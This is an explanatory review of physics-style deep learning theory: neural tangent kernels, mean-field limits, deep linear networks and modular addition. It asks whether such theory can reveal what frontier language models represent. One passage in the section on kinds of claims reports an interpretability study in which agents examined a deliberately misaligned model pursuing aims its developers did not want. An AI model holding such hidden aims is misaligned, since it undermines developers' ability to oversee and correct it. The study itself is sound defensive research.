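# Can physics-style theories of deep networks tell us what frontier models represent?

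## The question, the two positions and the terms they use

Physics-style theories of deep learning describe mathematically how neural networks learn, borrowing methods that physicists use for systems with many interacting parts. A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of adjustable numbers, called weights. A deep network passes its input through many layers of weights in turn. Physicists have studied neural networks since at least the early 1980s, and the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics was awarded for work on them.

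Most of the theory concerns networks far simpler than today's AI systems: networks whose weights are still random, networks of infinite size, or small networks that learn artificial tasks. Frontier models, the most capable models of their time, are very large networks that companies train on text and then by reinforcement learning, which makes the model more likely to produce answers that score well. Researchers disagree about whether the simple networks reveal anything about the large ones, and most sharply about whether they reveal what the large models represent internally. A developer might want to know how a model encodes the calendar or a map, and whether it encodes a plan to deceive its users.

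### Activations, training and loss

Frontier language models are transformers, a type of network introduced in 2017. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a long list of numbers. Each layer then updates every list twice. First, attention brings in information from earlier tokens, and then a multilayer perceptron (MLP) processes each list separately. After the final layer, the model uses the last token's list to compute a probability for every possible next token.

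The lists in between are the model's activations. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), which introduces a tool for translating activations into plain English, likens them to neural activity in the brain. Even a small model produces a great many of them. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues, 2026) uses Gemma 2 2B, a Google model with two billion weights. Gemma 2 2B has 26 layers and keeps 2,304 numbers per token at each layer, so a text of ten tokens produces about 600,000 activations at the layer outputs alone.

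Weights and activations are easy to confuse. The weights stay the same for every input once training is over, while the activations change with each new text. Training acts on the weights. It starts from random values, the initialization, and the model then reads text and tries to predict each next token. The penalty for each prediction is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next, and the average penalty is the loss:

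L = −(1/N) Σ log p(token i | all earlier tokens)

A probability of one half gives a loss of 0.69, and a probability of one in a hundred gives a loss of 4.6. After each batch of text, a procedure called gradient descent moves every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss. Meta trained its Llama 2 family of models this way on two trillion tokens. Nobody instructs the model to encode months or places, so if it learns to encode them, the only pressure to do so came from the loss.

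This long stage is called pretraining, and it produces a base model. Developers then post-train it on examples of good answers and with reinforcement learning to make the assistant that the public uses.

### What it means to represent a place or a month

A representation is the pattern of activations by which a network encodes an input or a concept. Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) demonstrated this for places in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*. They ran the names of 39,585 places through Llama 2 models and saved the activations at the last token of each name. They then fitted a linear probe, a matrix that multiplies the activations to estimate latitude and longitude. On places outside the fitting data, the probe for the largest model (70 billion weights) accounted for 91 percent of the variation in the coordinates. For sites within New York City, the figure was only 36 percent.

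A result like this shows that a probe can recover location from the activations, but not that the model holds a map. Gurnee and Tegmark point out that the model might encode only which country each place belongs to. A probe could then add up the country signals, each weighted by that country's latitude, so the probe would be supplying the geography. To check, they refitted the probe with whole countries left out. Its ranking error rose from 0.07 to 0.16, compared with 0.5 for guessing. The probe tended to place the missing countries correctly relative to other places but in the wrong absolute position, which they counted as weak evidence that the model itself encodes location.

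*Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) points out that probing gives only an upper bound on the information a model could use, because a network can carry information that none of its later steps draw on. To test whether a model uses the information, researchers edit its activations and see whether the output changes. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) describes such a test on Othello-GPT, a transformer trained on records of the board game Othello. When researchers altered the activations that a probe read as the state of the board, the model's output changed as expected. In the philosopher Harding's account, which *Representation in large language models* (2025) discusses, a system represents a property only relative to a task for which it uses information about that property.

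The months show why the condition matters. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, found that GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, two models with public weights, arrange the twelve months in calendar order around a circle, with month m near the point (cos 2πm/12, sin 2πm/12) in a suitable plane. They edited such circles in Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B and concluded that the models calculate with them. Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, reached a different conclusion for the closely related Llama 3.1 8B. When asked for the month six months after August, the model first adds 6 and 8, using the same neurons as for ordinary sums, and then converts 14 into February. When they copied the relevant activations from "6+8=" into an unrelated question about months, the model tended to answer February. Copying in the other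 direction produced the expected sum in over 60 percent of cases, sometimes with an extra 100 added.

The two findings may conflict less than they seem to. If the circle encodes which month the question mentions, then moving a point on the circle would change the answer whether or not the model does the addition there. Llama 3.1 8B has the circle but does not do the addition on it.

A feature is a property of the input that a network encodes in its activations, often as a direction. Activations further along that direction indicate more of the property. Researchers have not agreed on a formal definition. Engels and colleagues define a feature as a function from a subset of inputs to a list of one or more numbers, so the months of the year, represented as points on a circle, can count as a single two-dimensional feature.

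### Three kinds of claim

A theory of deep learning can include three kinds of claims about trained models, and evidence for one kind is often poor evidence for another.

Some claims concern aggregate quantities, mainly the loss. Under a scaling law, for example, the loss falls as a power of the model's size N, roughly L ∝ N^(−α), with similar relations for the amount of data and computation. A developer who knows nothing about what a model encodes can still use such a law to forecast how well a model ten times larger will predict text. Two models could reach the same loss and still encode the months of the year differently.

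Other claims concern the geometry of a family of concepts. Karkada and colleagues used how often words appear near each other in text to derive that a model's representations of the months should form a circle and those of historical years an open curve. *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (2026) extends the approach to further symmetries, including those among musical chords, where it yields the circle of fifths. These claims are about representations, but they describe what all models of similar text should have in common, so two models with opposite goals would presumably both put April next to May.

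The claims that bear most directly on safety are about one particular model, such as what it has encoded about its user or what goal it pursues. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* reports a test in which AI agents investigated a model that researchers had deliberately misaligned, meaning they had given it aims a developer would not want. Agents that could translate the model's activations into text did better than agents that could not, and they could succeed even without its training data. The evidence about the model's aim came from measurements of that single network, not from a theory of training.

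### What makes a theory physics-style

Physicists usually simplify a complicated system before solving it. One way is to take some quantity to an extreme. The ideal gas law, for example, assumes infinitely many particles and still describes real gases quite well. Another way is to study simple cases that can be solved exactly, such as the harmonic oscillator, which a researcher in the field recalls in *Thoughts on learning mechanics* meeting first in pendulums and years later in quantum field theory. Physics-style theories of deep networks predict the average case, meaning typical behaviour over random draws of weights and data, whereas much classical learning theory seeks guarantees for the worst case. They also predict coarse statistics, just as temperature and pressure summarize a gas without tracking individual molecules.

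*There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) is the fullest current statement of this programme for neural networks. Its fourteen researchers published it in April and revised it in November. They call the emerging theory "learning mechanics" and cite five lines of evidence for it, each with a counterpart in physics.

| Line of evidence | Example in deep learning | Counterpart in physics |
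|---|---|---|
| Solvable settings | Networks without nonlinear steps, whose learning equations have exact solutions in special cases | Harmonic oscillator, hydrogen atom |
| Simplifying limits | Networks with infinitely many neurons per layer | Ideal gas law |
| Simple empirical laws | Scaling laws for the loss | Laws of Kepler, Boyle and Hooke |
| Theories of hyperparameters (the settings, such as step size, that developers choose before training) | Rules for carrying a setting from a small model to a large one | Reynolds number in fluid flow |
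| Universal behaviour | Similar representations in networks of different design | Renormalization, in which most details wash out at larger scales |

In an interview with Imbue, an AI company that funds Simon's research, Kunin hoped that a theory would explain why these systems succeed, replace some of the trial and error in training them, and help people foresee their risks. Simon and colleagues also suggest that a theory of learning could help mechanistic interpretability, which tries to identify the features and algorithms inside trained networks. Researchers in that field make assumptions, for example that features correspond to directions and that only a few are active at once. A theory could explain when and why these assumptions hold, and how the mechanisms form during training.

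They also say that a mechanics of learning works at too fine a level to determine what a network's internal states mean, and that it would need interpretability for that. Their list of ten open problems includes formally defining "feature".

### The sceptical case

Sceptics hold that the theory misses the regime of large trained transformers, and their case comes down to four gaps.

Much of the early mathematics describes initial weights rather than trained ones. The first studies of infinitely wide networks covered only their statistics at initialization, before they had learned anything about months or places. Theorists then trained such networks in the most obvious limit and found that the internal representations hardly changed. This is called the kernel regime. A frontier model's representations come from training, so this mathematics does not explain them.

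The networks that theorists can solve are also idealized. They have no nonlinear steps, or only two layers, or infinite width, whereas a real transformer has dozens of nonlinear layers of finite width. Simon and colleagues concede that no unified framework yet covers networks that are nonlinear in both their data and their weights.

Many theoretical results assume random Gaussian inputs and a simple rule for the network to learn. Human text contains patterns that come from seasons, geography and grammar, and these presumably determine which concepts are worth encoding. Another open problem is what a theory of natural data would look like.

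The last gap is between pretraining and post-training. Gurnee and Tegmark and Karkada and colleagues all tested base models. Frontier models also go through reinforcement learning after pretraining, and if a model acquires goals its developers did not intend, it may well do so at that stage. Whether solvable models can usefully describe reinforcement learning is also an open question. Even if all four gaps were closed, a sceptic may doubt that average-case theory can explain an individual network. The reviewer in *Quick Paper Review* sees no hope that it will recover the algorithms of any one network.

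### The defenders' case

Defenders have a reply to each point. Even at infinite width, the theory can describe more than the initial weights. If the network's output starts out small enough, its internal representations still change substantially during training (the feature-learning regime). Simon and colleagues describe this as widely accepted.

Simon and colleagues defend idealization by analogy with a gas. Many theorists believe that a finite network is a noisy approximation to an infinite one, much as a grid of points approximates a smooth curve, and that the error shrinks as the network grows. Simon and colleagues call this the Discretization Hypothesis. Nobody has proved it, but they say it would be refuted if finite size had a general benefit that no other method could deliver. If the hypothesis holds, the theory should work best on very large models.

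Theorists can measure the statistics of real text instead of inventing them. Karkada and colleagues counted how often words occur together in 2.7 billion words of Wikipedia, worked out the geometry those counts should produce, and found a good match in Gemma 2 2B. Their proofs cover only word embeddings, a much simpler kind of model that assigns each word one fixed list of numbers, so the theory could have failed when tested on Gemma, a transformer.

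Defenders have a weaker reply on post-training. Simon and colleagues cite evidence that a language model behaves almost as a linear function of its weights during fine-tuning, which is the case theorists understand best. This may not hold for long reinforcement learning. Defenders add that a theory can be useful before it is complete, since partial results already guide the choice of training settings and could give interpretability better-defined concepts. Hoogland (2025), in *Singular Learning Theory and AI Safety*, makes the argument with the example of steam engines, which came before the science that explained them. Engineers needed that science to prevent disasters.

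Both sides need access to a model's activations to test claims about its representations, which in practice means having its weights. Anyone can inspect Gemma, Llama, Mistral or GPT-2, because their developers publish the weights. The companies behind the leading closed models keep theirs private. Anthropic can read the activations of its Claude models, but outsiders cannot repeat the measurement. Most tests therefore use smaller models. The 70-billion-weight Llama 2 that Gurnee and Tegmark probed is large for this literature, and the Gemma model that Karkada and colleagues used is about a thirty-fifth of its size.

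## Theory at initialization and in the kernel limit

The most complete mathematical theory of deep learning describes networks whose weights are random or have barely moved from their random initial values. It covers transformers as well as simpler architectures, and the sceptics' first objection is to this theory. Experiments have since measured how far real networks depart from it, and theorists have tried to adapt it to trained models.

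### Very wide random networks

Consider a network with one hidden layer of N neurons:

f(x) = (1/√N) Σ aᵢ φ(wᵢ·x)

Here x is the input, wᵢ contains the weights into neuron i, φ is a nonlinear function, and aᵢ is the weight from neuron i to the output. Before training, all the weights are independent random draws with mean zero, so for any one input, f(x) is a sum of N independent random terms. By the central limit theorem, its distribution approaches a Gaussian (a bell curve) as N grows, and the factor 1/√N keeps the spread constant. The same argument shows that the outputs for several inputs are jointly Gaussian. A random function with this property is called a Gaussian process. Its covariance measures how strongly the outputs for two inputs vary together. If the mean is zero, the covariance describes the process completely.

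Neal proved this for one hidden layer in 1996. Lee, Bahri and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Neural Networks as Gaussian Processes*, and Matthews, Rowland and colleagues (2018), in *Gaussian Process Behaviour in Wide Deep Neural Networks*, extended the result to deep networks. In a deep network, the covariance at each layer determines the covariance at the next:

K(next layer) = σ² · E[φ(u) φ(v)]

In this formula, u and v are Gaussian variables with the current layer's covariance, E is the average over them, and σ² sets the size of the random weights. Signal-propagation theory studies what happens when this step is repeated many times. Suppose φ is the ReLU function, which replaces negative numbers with zero, and σ² is chosen to keep the signals at a constant size. Two inputs at right angles start with a similarity of zero, which rises to 0.32 after one layer, 0.49 after two and 0.60 after three.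 In a very deep network of this kind, all inputs end up looking alike. With some other nonlinear functions, large weights instead drive nearly identical inputs apart. Signals travel furthest near the boundary between these two behaviours, which helps developers choose the size of the initial weights.

These similarities depend only on how similar the inputs are. If a language model starts with a separate random list of numbers for each word, April is about as close to November as to May.

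Even so, Gaussian processes can make good predictions. Lee and colleagues applied them to handwritten digits and small photographs by conditioning the random functions on the training data. The Gaussian process was usually more accurate than trained networks, though the gap narrowed as the networks got wider. So accurate prediction does not require learned representations, at least on small tasks.

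### Training as kernel regression

Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018), in *Neural Tangent Kernel*, worked out what gradient descent does to a very wide network. Their argument starts by approximating the network near its initial weights θ₀ by a straight-line formula:

f(x; θ) ≈ f(x; θ₀) + ∇f(x; θ₀)·(θ − θ₀)

The gradient ∇f(x; θ₀) lists, for each weight, how much the output for x would change if that weight moved slightly. The approximation is linear in the weights but can still be a complicated function of the input.

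Now train on one example, an input x′ with correct answer y′, using half the squared error as the loss. A step of size η changes the weights by −η (f(x′) − y′) ∇f(x′). Substituting this into the approximation gives the change in the output for any other input x:

Δf(x) = −η (f(x′) − y′) K(x, x′), where K(x, x′) = ∇f(x)·∇f(x′)

K, the neural tangent kernel, is large when changing the same weights moves the outputs for x and x′ in the same direction, so that training on one input also changes the prediction for the other. *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* (2026) compares the kernel to a frozen interaction between magnetic spins.

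At infinite width, K no longer depends on the particular random weights, and it stays constant throughout training. The changes from all the steps can then be added up exactly. If X is the set of training inputs and y their correct answers, the network ends up computing

f(x) = f₀(x) + K(x, X) K(X, X)⁻¹ (y − f₀(X))

where f₀ is the output before training. This is kernel regression, a standard statistical method that predicts the answer for a new input from its similarity to the training inputs. The result holds for nearly all the architectures in current use, according to Wenger, Dangel and Kristiadi (2023), in *On the Disconnect Between Theory and Practice of Neural Networks*.

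### How the output can change while the hidden layer does not

A small example shows why the kernel stays constant. Take the two-layer network above with N = 10,000 ReLU neurons and the single input x = 1. Draw each wᵢ from a standard Gaussian and set each aᵢ to +1 or −1 at random. Suppose training has to raise the output by 1.

About 5,000 neurons have a positive wᵢ and are therefore active. For each of these, the output changes by 1/√N = 0.01 per unit of change in wᵢ. The kernel K(1, 1) is the sum of the squared gradients. The weights into the active neurons contribute 5,000 × 0.01² = 0.5, and the output weights contribute another 0.5 on average, for a total of 1. To raise the output by 1, gradient descent therefore moves each weight by its own gradient. Each active wᵢ moves by 0.01, and the output weights move by similarly small amounts.

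These tiny movements all push the output the same way, so their effects add up to 1. The hidden layer, however, has changed by only about 1 percent of its size. At a width of one million, the change would be 0.1 percent. (If the output scale is 1/N instead of 1/√N, the hidden weights must move much further, and the network learns features even at infinite width.)

This is why the kernel limit cannot describe learned representations. If the network's representation of April starts out no closer to that of May than to that of November, it stays that way, even if the network learns to answer every question about the calendar. *NTK/GP Models of Neural Nets Can’t Learn Features* points out that pretraining a network before adapting it to another task would be pointless in the kernel limit, since the hidden layers would be no more useful than random ones. *Mathematical Models of Overparameterized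 Neural Networks* (2020), a review by theorists, concludes that the kernel theory "completely fails to explain the benefit of feature learning".

Theorists therefore define feature learning as a change in the kernel during training. The definition is precise, but *Alternating Gradient Flows* (2025) notes that it offers limited interpretability. A change in the kernel shows that the network has learned some features, but not which concepts they correspond to.

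### Tests on real networks

In *Limitations of the NTK for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning*, Vyas, Bansal and Nakkiran (2022) tested how well the limit approximates real networks. They trained a small image network to tell dogs from horses in realistic synthetic pictures, and compared it with the infinite-width kernel and the "empirical" kernel, which is computed from the network's initial weights at its actual width. They gave all three the same training settings so that the three would coincide at infinite width. They then measured how quickly test error fell as the number of training images n grew, fitting the error roughly as n^(−β).

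| Learner | Exponent β | Extra data needed to halve the error, on a pure power law |
|---|---|---|
| Trained network | 0.307 | about 10 times as much |
| Infinite-width kernel | 0.213 | about 26 times as much |
| Empirical kernel at initialization | 0.185 | about 42 times as much |

The network kept its advantage at a quarter of its original width and at sixteen times that width. With 4,000 training images, widening the network first lowered its error, then raised it towards that of the infinite-width kernel. So real networks do approach the limit, but in this case doing so made them worse. Lee and colleagues had seen the opposite trend.

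In one check more favourable to the theory, the network's exponent dropped to 0.204, close to those of the kernels, when the learning rate was 1,000 times smaller. Large training steps may therefore account for much of the network's advantage. But on a simpler artificial task, the network still beat both kernels with very small steps.

Wenger and colleagues asked whether the kernel theory gives good practical advice, and tried it in three areas:

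- **Optimization.** Near the kernel limit, certain faster training methods should work well, provided that the network's gradients stay stable as its weights move. The networks they tested all failed the stability condition, including a two-layer network with ten million neurons and only 16 training points.
- **Decisions under uncertainty.** They used networks to choose actions and learn from the rewards. When they set the amount of exploration by kernel theory, the results were often no better than random choice. Making the network ten times wider made no visible difference.
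- **Forgetting.** The theory suggests that wider networks should forget less of an old task while learning a new one. This held for a shallow network. Deeper image networks did not forget less when trained to high accuracy, and their weights kept moving substantially however wide they were.

Depth makes the problem worse. In one proof that Wenger and colleagues cite, the required width grows with the sixth power of the depth. Ignoring constants, the 26 layers of Gemma 2 2B would require a width of about 300 million, while the model's actual width is 2,304. The proof concerns simpler networks and gives a sufficient width, so a smaller one might be enough, but the gap is very large.

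Neither group tested a language model, and their image networks were small. Their results are still strong evidence against using the initial kernel as a model of a trained network. The kernel may still help rank tasks by difficulty, even where it predicts the trained network poorly. Ortiz-Jiménez, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2021), in *What can linearized neural networks actually say about generalization?*, found that tasks that align well with the initial kernel tend to be easier for a deep network to learn.

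### Corrections for finite width

*The Principles of Deep Learning Theory* (Roberts, Yaida and Hanin, 2021) starts from the infinite-width limit and adds corrections of order one over the width, as physicists often do to improve a theory of an idealized limit. In this theory, the size of the corrections depends on the network's depth divided by its width. Neurons do not interact and representations do not change when this ratio is zero, but when it is small and positive, neurons interact weakly, the kernel changes during training, and the network learns some representations. *Why is AI hard and Physics simple?* (Roberts, 2021) describes the strict infinite-width limit as a toy model of limited use and argues that the corrected theory is useful for real networks.

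Gemma 2 2B's depth-to-width ratio seems small enough for the theory, at about 0.01 (26/2,304, counting each transformer layer once). But the theory also requires the network to be wide compared with its training set, as Vyas and colleagues point out, and almost all real networks have far more training examples than neurons per layer.

Some extensions of kernel theory correct it by letting the kernel change, but assume that the higher-order terms governing that change stay fixed. Vyas and colleagues also tested this idea by adding the second-order term to their linear approximation and training the resulting model on the dog and horse images. Its error still fell more slowly with extra data than the network's did. This was one type of correction on one image task, so it does not refute the whole approach. But it suggests that the corrections share part of the kernel's failure, because they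 still start from a network whose features barely move. The circle of months in GPT-2 and Mistral 7B is more than a small adjustment to a random arrangement.

### Fine-tuning language models

Kernel theory works better when training starts from a pretrained model, which already has useful features. The kernel's definition does not require random weights, so theorists can compute it at the pretrained weights.

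In *A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, Malladi, Wettig and colleagues (2022) tried this on RoBERTa-base, a 125-million-weight transformer that fills in missing words. They used 14 classification tasks, with 16 or 64 training examples per category, and phrased each task as a blank for the model to fill. For instance, they could add "It was" to a film review and let the model choose between "great" and "terrible".

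On 12 of the tasks, kernel regression consistently reached at least 90 percent of the performance of ordinary fine-tuning. On 8 of these, fine-tuning itself also behaved roughly as the theory requires. The test for this was fairly loose, since a linear approximation only had to recover half of the improvement from fine-tuning. With 64 examples per category, the kernel scored 89.2 percent on one sentiment task, against 89.7 percent for fine-tuning. On a task of sorting questions by type, it scored only 77.8 percent, against 93.2 percent for fine-tuning. The prompt for that task was just a colon, which probably gave the model too little information about the task. Malladi and colleagues also proved that fine-tuning approaches kernel behaviour at infinite width if the pretrained model can already solve the prompted task. A model that can't already solve the task has to change more during fine-tuning.

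Developers can also push fine-tuning towards the linear regime. In *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models*, Rahimi Afzal, Esmaeilbeig and colleagues (2026) added a penalty for moving away from the pretrained weights. On a sentiment task, again with RoBERTa-base, the penalty reduced the distance the weights moved from 2.52 to 0.34, while accuracy fell only from 91.6 to 91.2 percent. But the model was still not fully linear. On one measure, the difference between its predictions and those of its linear approximation shrank by only about a fifth.

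For larger language models, researchers rely on a weaker assumption. Ren and Sutherland (2025), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, analyse how each training step on one example changes the model's predictions on others. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026), which applies their method to models that refuse too many harmless requests, writes the change approximately as

Δ log π(y | x′) ≈ −η · A(x′) · K(x′, x) · G(x, y)

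Here π(y | x′) is the probability of response y to prompt x′. G is the push from the training example, K is the current kernel, which carries that push over to x′, and A converts the result into a change in log-probability. The formula describes a single small step, so it holds even if the kernel changes later. According to *Why Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Enables MLLMs Preserve Prior Knowledge Better* (2025), Ren and Sutherland also found that the relative influence of one example on others stays roughly stable during fine-tuning. *Mining Useful General Data for Low-Resource Domain Adaptation* (2025) similarly reports that a language model's kernel changes in size during fine-tuning, but its direction changes very little. The paper attributes this to the model mostly amplifying features it already has.

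If that is right, a briefly fine-tuned model should represent the world much as its base model does. This would narrow the gap between pretraining and post-training that sceptics complain about. It would also mean that the interesting representations were formed during pretraining. The kernel theory takes the pretrained model as its starting point and does not explain how those representations formed. But the clearest tests so far used a small model and at most a few hundred examples per task.

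### Kernels computed from trained networks

The kernel at the trained weights depends on what the network has learned, so researchers can use it to study that network. *Learning the Geometry of Materials Space with Trained Neural Tangent Kernels* (2026) gives an example from materials science, in which a trained network's kernel places related materials close together even when their chemical compositions are very different.

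Vyas and colleagues trained their image network on a set of pictures, computed the trained network's kernel, and fitted that kernel to the same pictures. The kernel performed about as well as the network. But kernels from networks trained on 16,000 or 64,000 pictures fell behind the network when fitted to larger sets. The network's features kept improving with more data, so a kernel computed at one point in training could not replace the full training run.

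Such kernels can be used for data attribution, which means tracing a model's behaviour back to particular training examples. K(x, x′) estimates how much a training step on x′ would affect the output for x. *Mining Useful General Data for Low-Resource Domain Adaptation* uses this estimate to select general training data that should help a model in a specialized field with little data. Computing the exact kernel for a large language model would take too much computing power, so such methods have to approximate it.

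Researchers can also use the kernel to find features. For 1,000 inputs, the kernel is a 1,000 by 1,000 table of similarities. Its leading eigenvectors, the main patterns in the table, each assign one number to every input. An eigenvector could correspond to a feature, for example by assigning high numbers to unfinished sentences whose next word is a verb. *Finding Features in Neural Networks with the Empirical NTK* (2025) reports that the leading eigenvectors match the known features in two kinds of toy network, one of which stores more features than it has dimensions.

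The accompanying paper, Lin (2025), *Feature Identification via the Empirical NTK*, gives the details for the other toy network, which learns to add numbers modulo 29. Researchers already knew that such a network represents numbers as waves of different frequencies. The kernel has two groups of 56 strong patterns. The first group matches the waves for the two separate inputs and is present even before training. Lin traces this to a symmetry in the data and the network's design, so the initial kernel sometimes contains some information about what the network will learn. The second group matches the waves for the sum and difference of the inputs. This match develops gradually during training, changing fastest around the time the network starts to generalize to new sums.

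Lin then studied Gemma-3-270M, a language model with 270 million weights, using 1,024 short passages from simple children's stories. She looked for patterns that separated passages by the grammar of the next word, such as whether it was a noun or in the past tense. As a baseline, she used principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which the activations vary most. The kernel did better on 13 of 14 grammatical features. For plurals, it scored 0.80 against 0.72, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The exception was third-person forms, where it scored 0.84 against 0.86.

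This result comes closest, among the kernel results, to showing what a trained language model represents. But the model is small, and Lin chose in advance which grammatical features to check for. The evidence is also correlational, as she has not shown that changing one of these patterns would change the model's behaviour. The original theory does not justify the method either, because these networks are well outside the kernel regime. Lin calls it a "theoretically-motivated empirical conjecture".

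## Theory of networks that learn features, and small tasks solved exactly

An infinitely wide network's hidden layer can still learn if theorists scale the output differently. They have used this second limit, and networks without nonlinear steps, to work out what some small networks learn to represent.

### Dividing by N instead of √N

The two-layer network of the kernel limit divides the sum over its neurons by √N. Dividing by N instead gives

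f(x) = (1/N) Σ aᵢ φ(wᵢ·x)

which is the average contribution of a neuron. Consider again 10,000 ReLU neurons with the single input x = 1, and suppose that training has to raise the output by 1. Each of the 5,000 or so active neurons now changes the output by 1/N = 0.0001 per unit of change in wᵢ, a hundredth of the earlier figure. The kernel, which adds up squared gradients, shrinks from 1 to 0.0001. The straight-line approximation then requires each active wᵢ to move by 0.0001/0.0001 = 1, about the size of its initial value. With a million neurons, the answer is still 1.

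The straight-line approximation is inaccurate for movements this large, so the true figure is somewhat different, but it does not shrink as the network gets wider. The gradients do shrink, and theorists compensate by raising the learning rate in proportion to N. The output also starts very close to zero because the random positive and negative contributions average out.

The output scale matters in small networks too. Simon and colleagues reproduced an experiment in which a network of 200 neurons learns to imitate a network of three neurons. When they multiplied the output by 0.1, the weights grew and gathered around the directions of those three neurons, but when they multiplied it by 30, the weights hardly moved, although the loss still fell. They compare the first case to a material that deforms permanently under a large force, and the second to one that stretches slightly under a small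 force.

In deeper networks, the features can change even though individual weights barely move. *Infinite-width limit of deep linear neural networks* (2022) shows that in a network of width N, weights in the middle layers start at a size of about 1/√N and move by only about 1/N. Each neuron sums N inputs. The initial random weights partly cancel in this sum, but the changes line up, so N changes of size 1/N have a combined effect of order one.

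### How the neurons and their background determine each other

If the output is an average over very many neurons, replacing one neuron makes no difference to it. Only the distribution of the neurons' weights matters. Physicists would call this a mean-field theory, because it describes each neuron as responding to the average effect of all the others. The theory has to close a loop:

1. All the neurons together produce the output f(x), which leaves an error y(x) − f(x) on each training input. This is the background.
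2. A single neuron is too small to affect the background, but the background affects the neuron. Training pushes its weights towards values that would reduce the remaining error. Because of randomness in the initial weights or in training, different neurons respond differently, so the background determines a distribution of neurons.
3. Averaging over this distribution gives an output, which must equal the f(x) from the first step.

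The last condition, called self-consistency, is often enough to determine the trained network's statistics. In *Mean field sequence*, Dmitry Vaintrob and Lauren Greenspan compare a neuron to a bakery, which is affected by the economy but has almost no effect on it, even though the economy consists of businesses like it.

Vaintrob and Greenspan, who work on physics-based interpretability at the research organization Principles of Intelligence, tested the loop on a wide two-layer network, which they trained on a task with two inputs. Each hidden neuron has two input weights, so they could plot it as a point on a plane. After training, the points formed a cloverleaf. They then trained 2,048 single neurons separately, each on the error that the full network left behind. Together, these neurons formed the same cloverleaf, and a network built from them had a very similar loss. When they used the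 wrong background, one closer to the kernel limit, the new neurons did not match it.

This demonstrates the loop well, though on about the simplest possible task. They also point out that two-layer networks are a special case, because a neuron in a deeper network responds to other layers that are also changing.

Neurons that respond separately can still cooperate. In *Generalization and infinite width* (2026), Vaintrob suggests thinking of each neuron as having a job. If a network learns a logical circuit, for example, the jobs in a layer can correspond to the circuit's gates, with many interchangeable neurons doing each job. Someone interpreting such a network would need to identify the jobs rather than study the neurons one at a time. Vaintrob also calls "feature learning" a silly name, because the theory shows only that the hidden layers change, not which concepts they come to encode.

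### Which distinctions a linear network learns first

Researchers can say more about concepts when the network has no nonlinear steps. A deep linear network multiplies its input by one weight matrix after another, for example y = W₂W₁x. A single matrix could compute the same function, but depth changes how the network learns because each layer's gradient depends on the other layers' weights.

Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013), in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning in deep linear neural networks*, solved this case. They start from the correlations between inputs and correct outputs and split them into modes. Each mode links one pattern in the inputs to one pattern in the outputs, and its singular value s measures the strength of the link. If the inputs are uncorrelated and the initial weights line up with the modes, each mode develops independently. The amount u that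 the network has learned of a mode follows

τ du/dt = 2u(s − u)

where τ is one over the learning rate. Growth is slow while u is small, then fast, and it stops when u reaches s. The time this takes is roughly proportional to 1/s, so the network learns strong modes first.

Suppose a network learns five properties of a whale, a mouse, an oak and a daisy. Four of the properties separate the animals from the plants: moving, eating, having roots and having leaves. The fifth separates the large ones from the small ones. If +1 and −1 stand for yes and no, the correlations have exactly two modes. The animal–plant mode has s = 4, because four properties agree on it, and the size mode has s = 2. With τ = 1 and both modes starting at u = 0.000001, the solution gives:

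| Time | Animal–plant mode learned | Size mode learned |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 69% | 0% |
| 3 | 100% | 8% |
| 4 | 100% | 82% |
| 5 | 100% | 100% |

The solution also describes the hidden layer, where the whale is about five times as far from the oak as from the mouse at time 3, but only 1.4 times as far by the end of training. With a single hidden neuron, the network would learn only the stronger mode and would never distinguish the whale from the mouse.

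Saxe and colleagues compared their formula with simulations on 32 items whose properties came from a branching tree. Linear networks that started from small random weights followed the formula reasonably well. Networks with a nonlinear step did too, although Saxe and colleagues warned that this probably depends on the problem.

Deep linear networks thus directly link the statistics of the data to the geometry of the representations. But a linear network cannot learn a task in which the effect of one input depends on another, even one as simple as adding hours on a clock.

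### Modular addition

Modular addition is addition with wrap-around; for example, six months after August is February. Rubin, Seroussi and Ringel (2023), in *Grokking as a First Order Phase Transition in Two Layer Networks*, use mean-field theory to study how a network learns it. The network receives two numbers n and m between 0 and P − 1, where P is prime, and must give the remainder when n + m is divided by P. Each number switches on one of P inputs. Each hidden neuron squares the sum of the two weights it receives, and the network has one output for each possible answer.

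They assume an unusual kind of training, which combines gradient descent with a penalty on large weights and constant random noise of strength σ². After long enough, the weights keep fluctuating but their distribution settles. This distribution is the same as in Bayesian statistics, where one starts with a probability for every possible set of weights and updates it on the data. The probability p(w) that a neuron has input weights w satisfies

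−log p(w) = |w|²/(2σ_w²) − (σ_a²/2N) |Σ t(x) φ(w·x)|² + constant

where the sum runs over the training inputs, t(x) is the remaining error divided by σ², and σ_w² and σ_a² set the sizes of the input and output weights. Large weights make a neuron less probable. A match between its activations and the remaining error makes it more probable.

The rest of the loop is kernel regression:

f = Q(Q + σ²I)⁻¹y, where Q(x, x′) = σ_a² E[φ(w·x) φ(w·x′)]

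Here I is the identity matrix and E is the average over p(w). Unlike in the kernel limit, the kernel Q depends on what the neurons have learned. The error determines the neurons, which determine the kernel, which in turn determines the error.

Rubin and colleagues prove that the kernel's basic patterns are waves with some frequency k in n and k′ in m. Their proof uses the fact that adding q to n and q′ to m only shifts the correct answer by q + q′. The task therefore looks the same after any such shift, and the patterns that keep their form when shifted are waves. Multiplying both numbers by the same constant also leaves the task unchanged, which makes all the waves with k = k′ equally strong. The correct answers consist entirely of these waves, because a wave with the same frequency in both numbers depends only on n + m. This reduces a problem with hundreds of thousands of weights to one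 unknown, since the remaining error is the pattern of correct answers times a single number r, which falls from 1 as the network learns.

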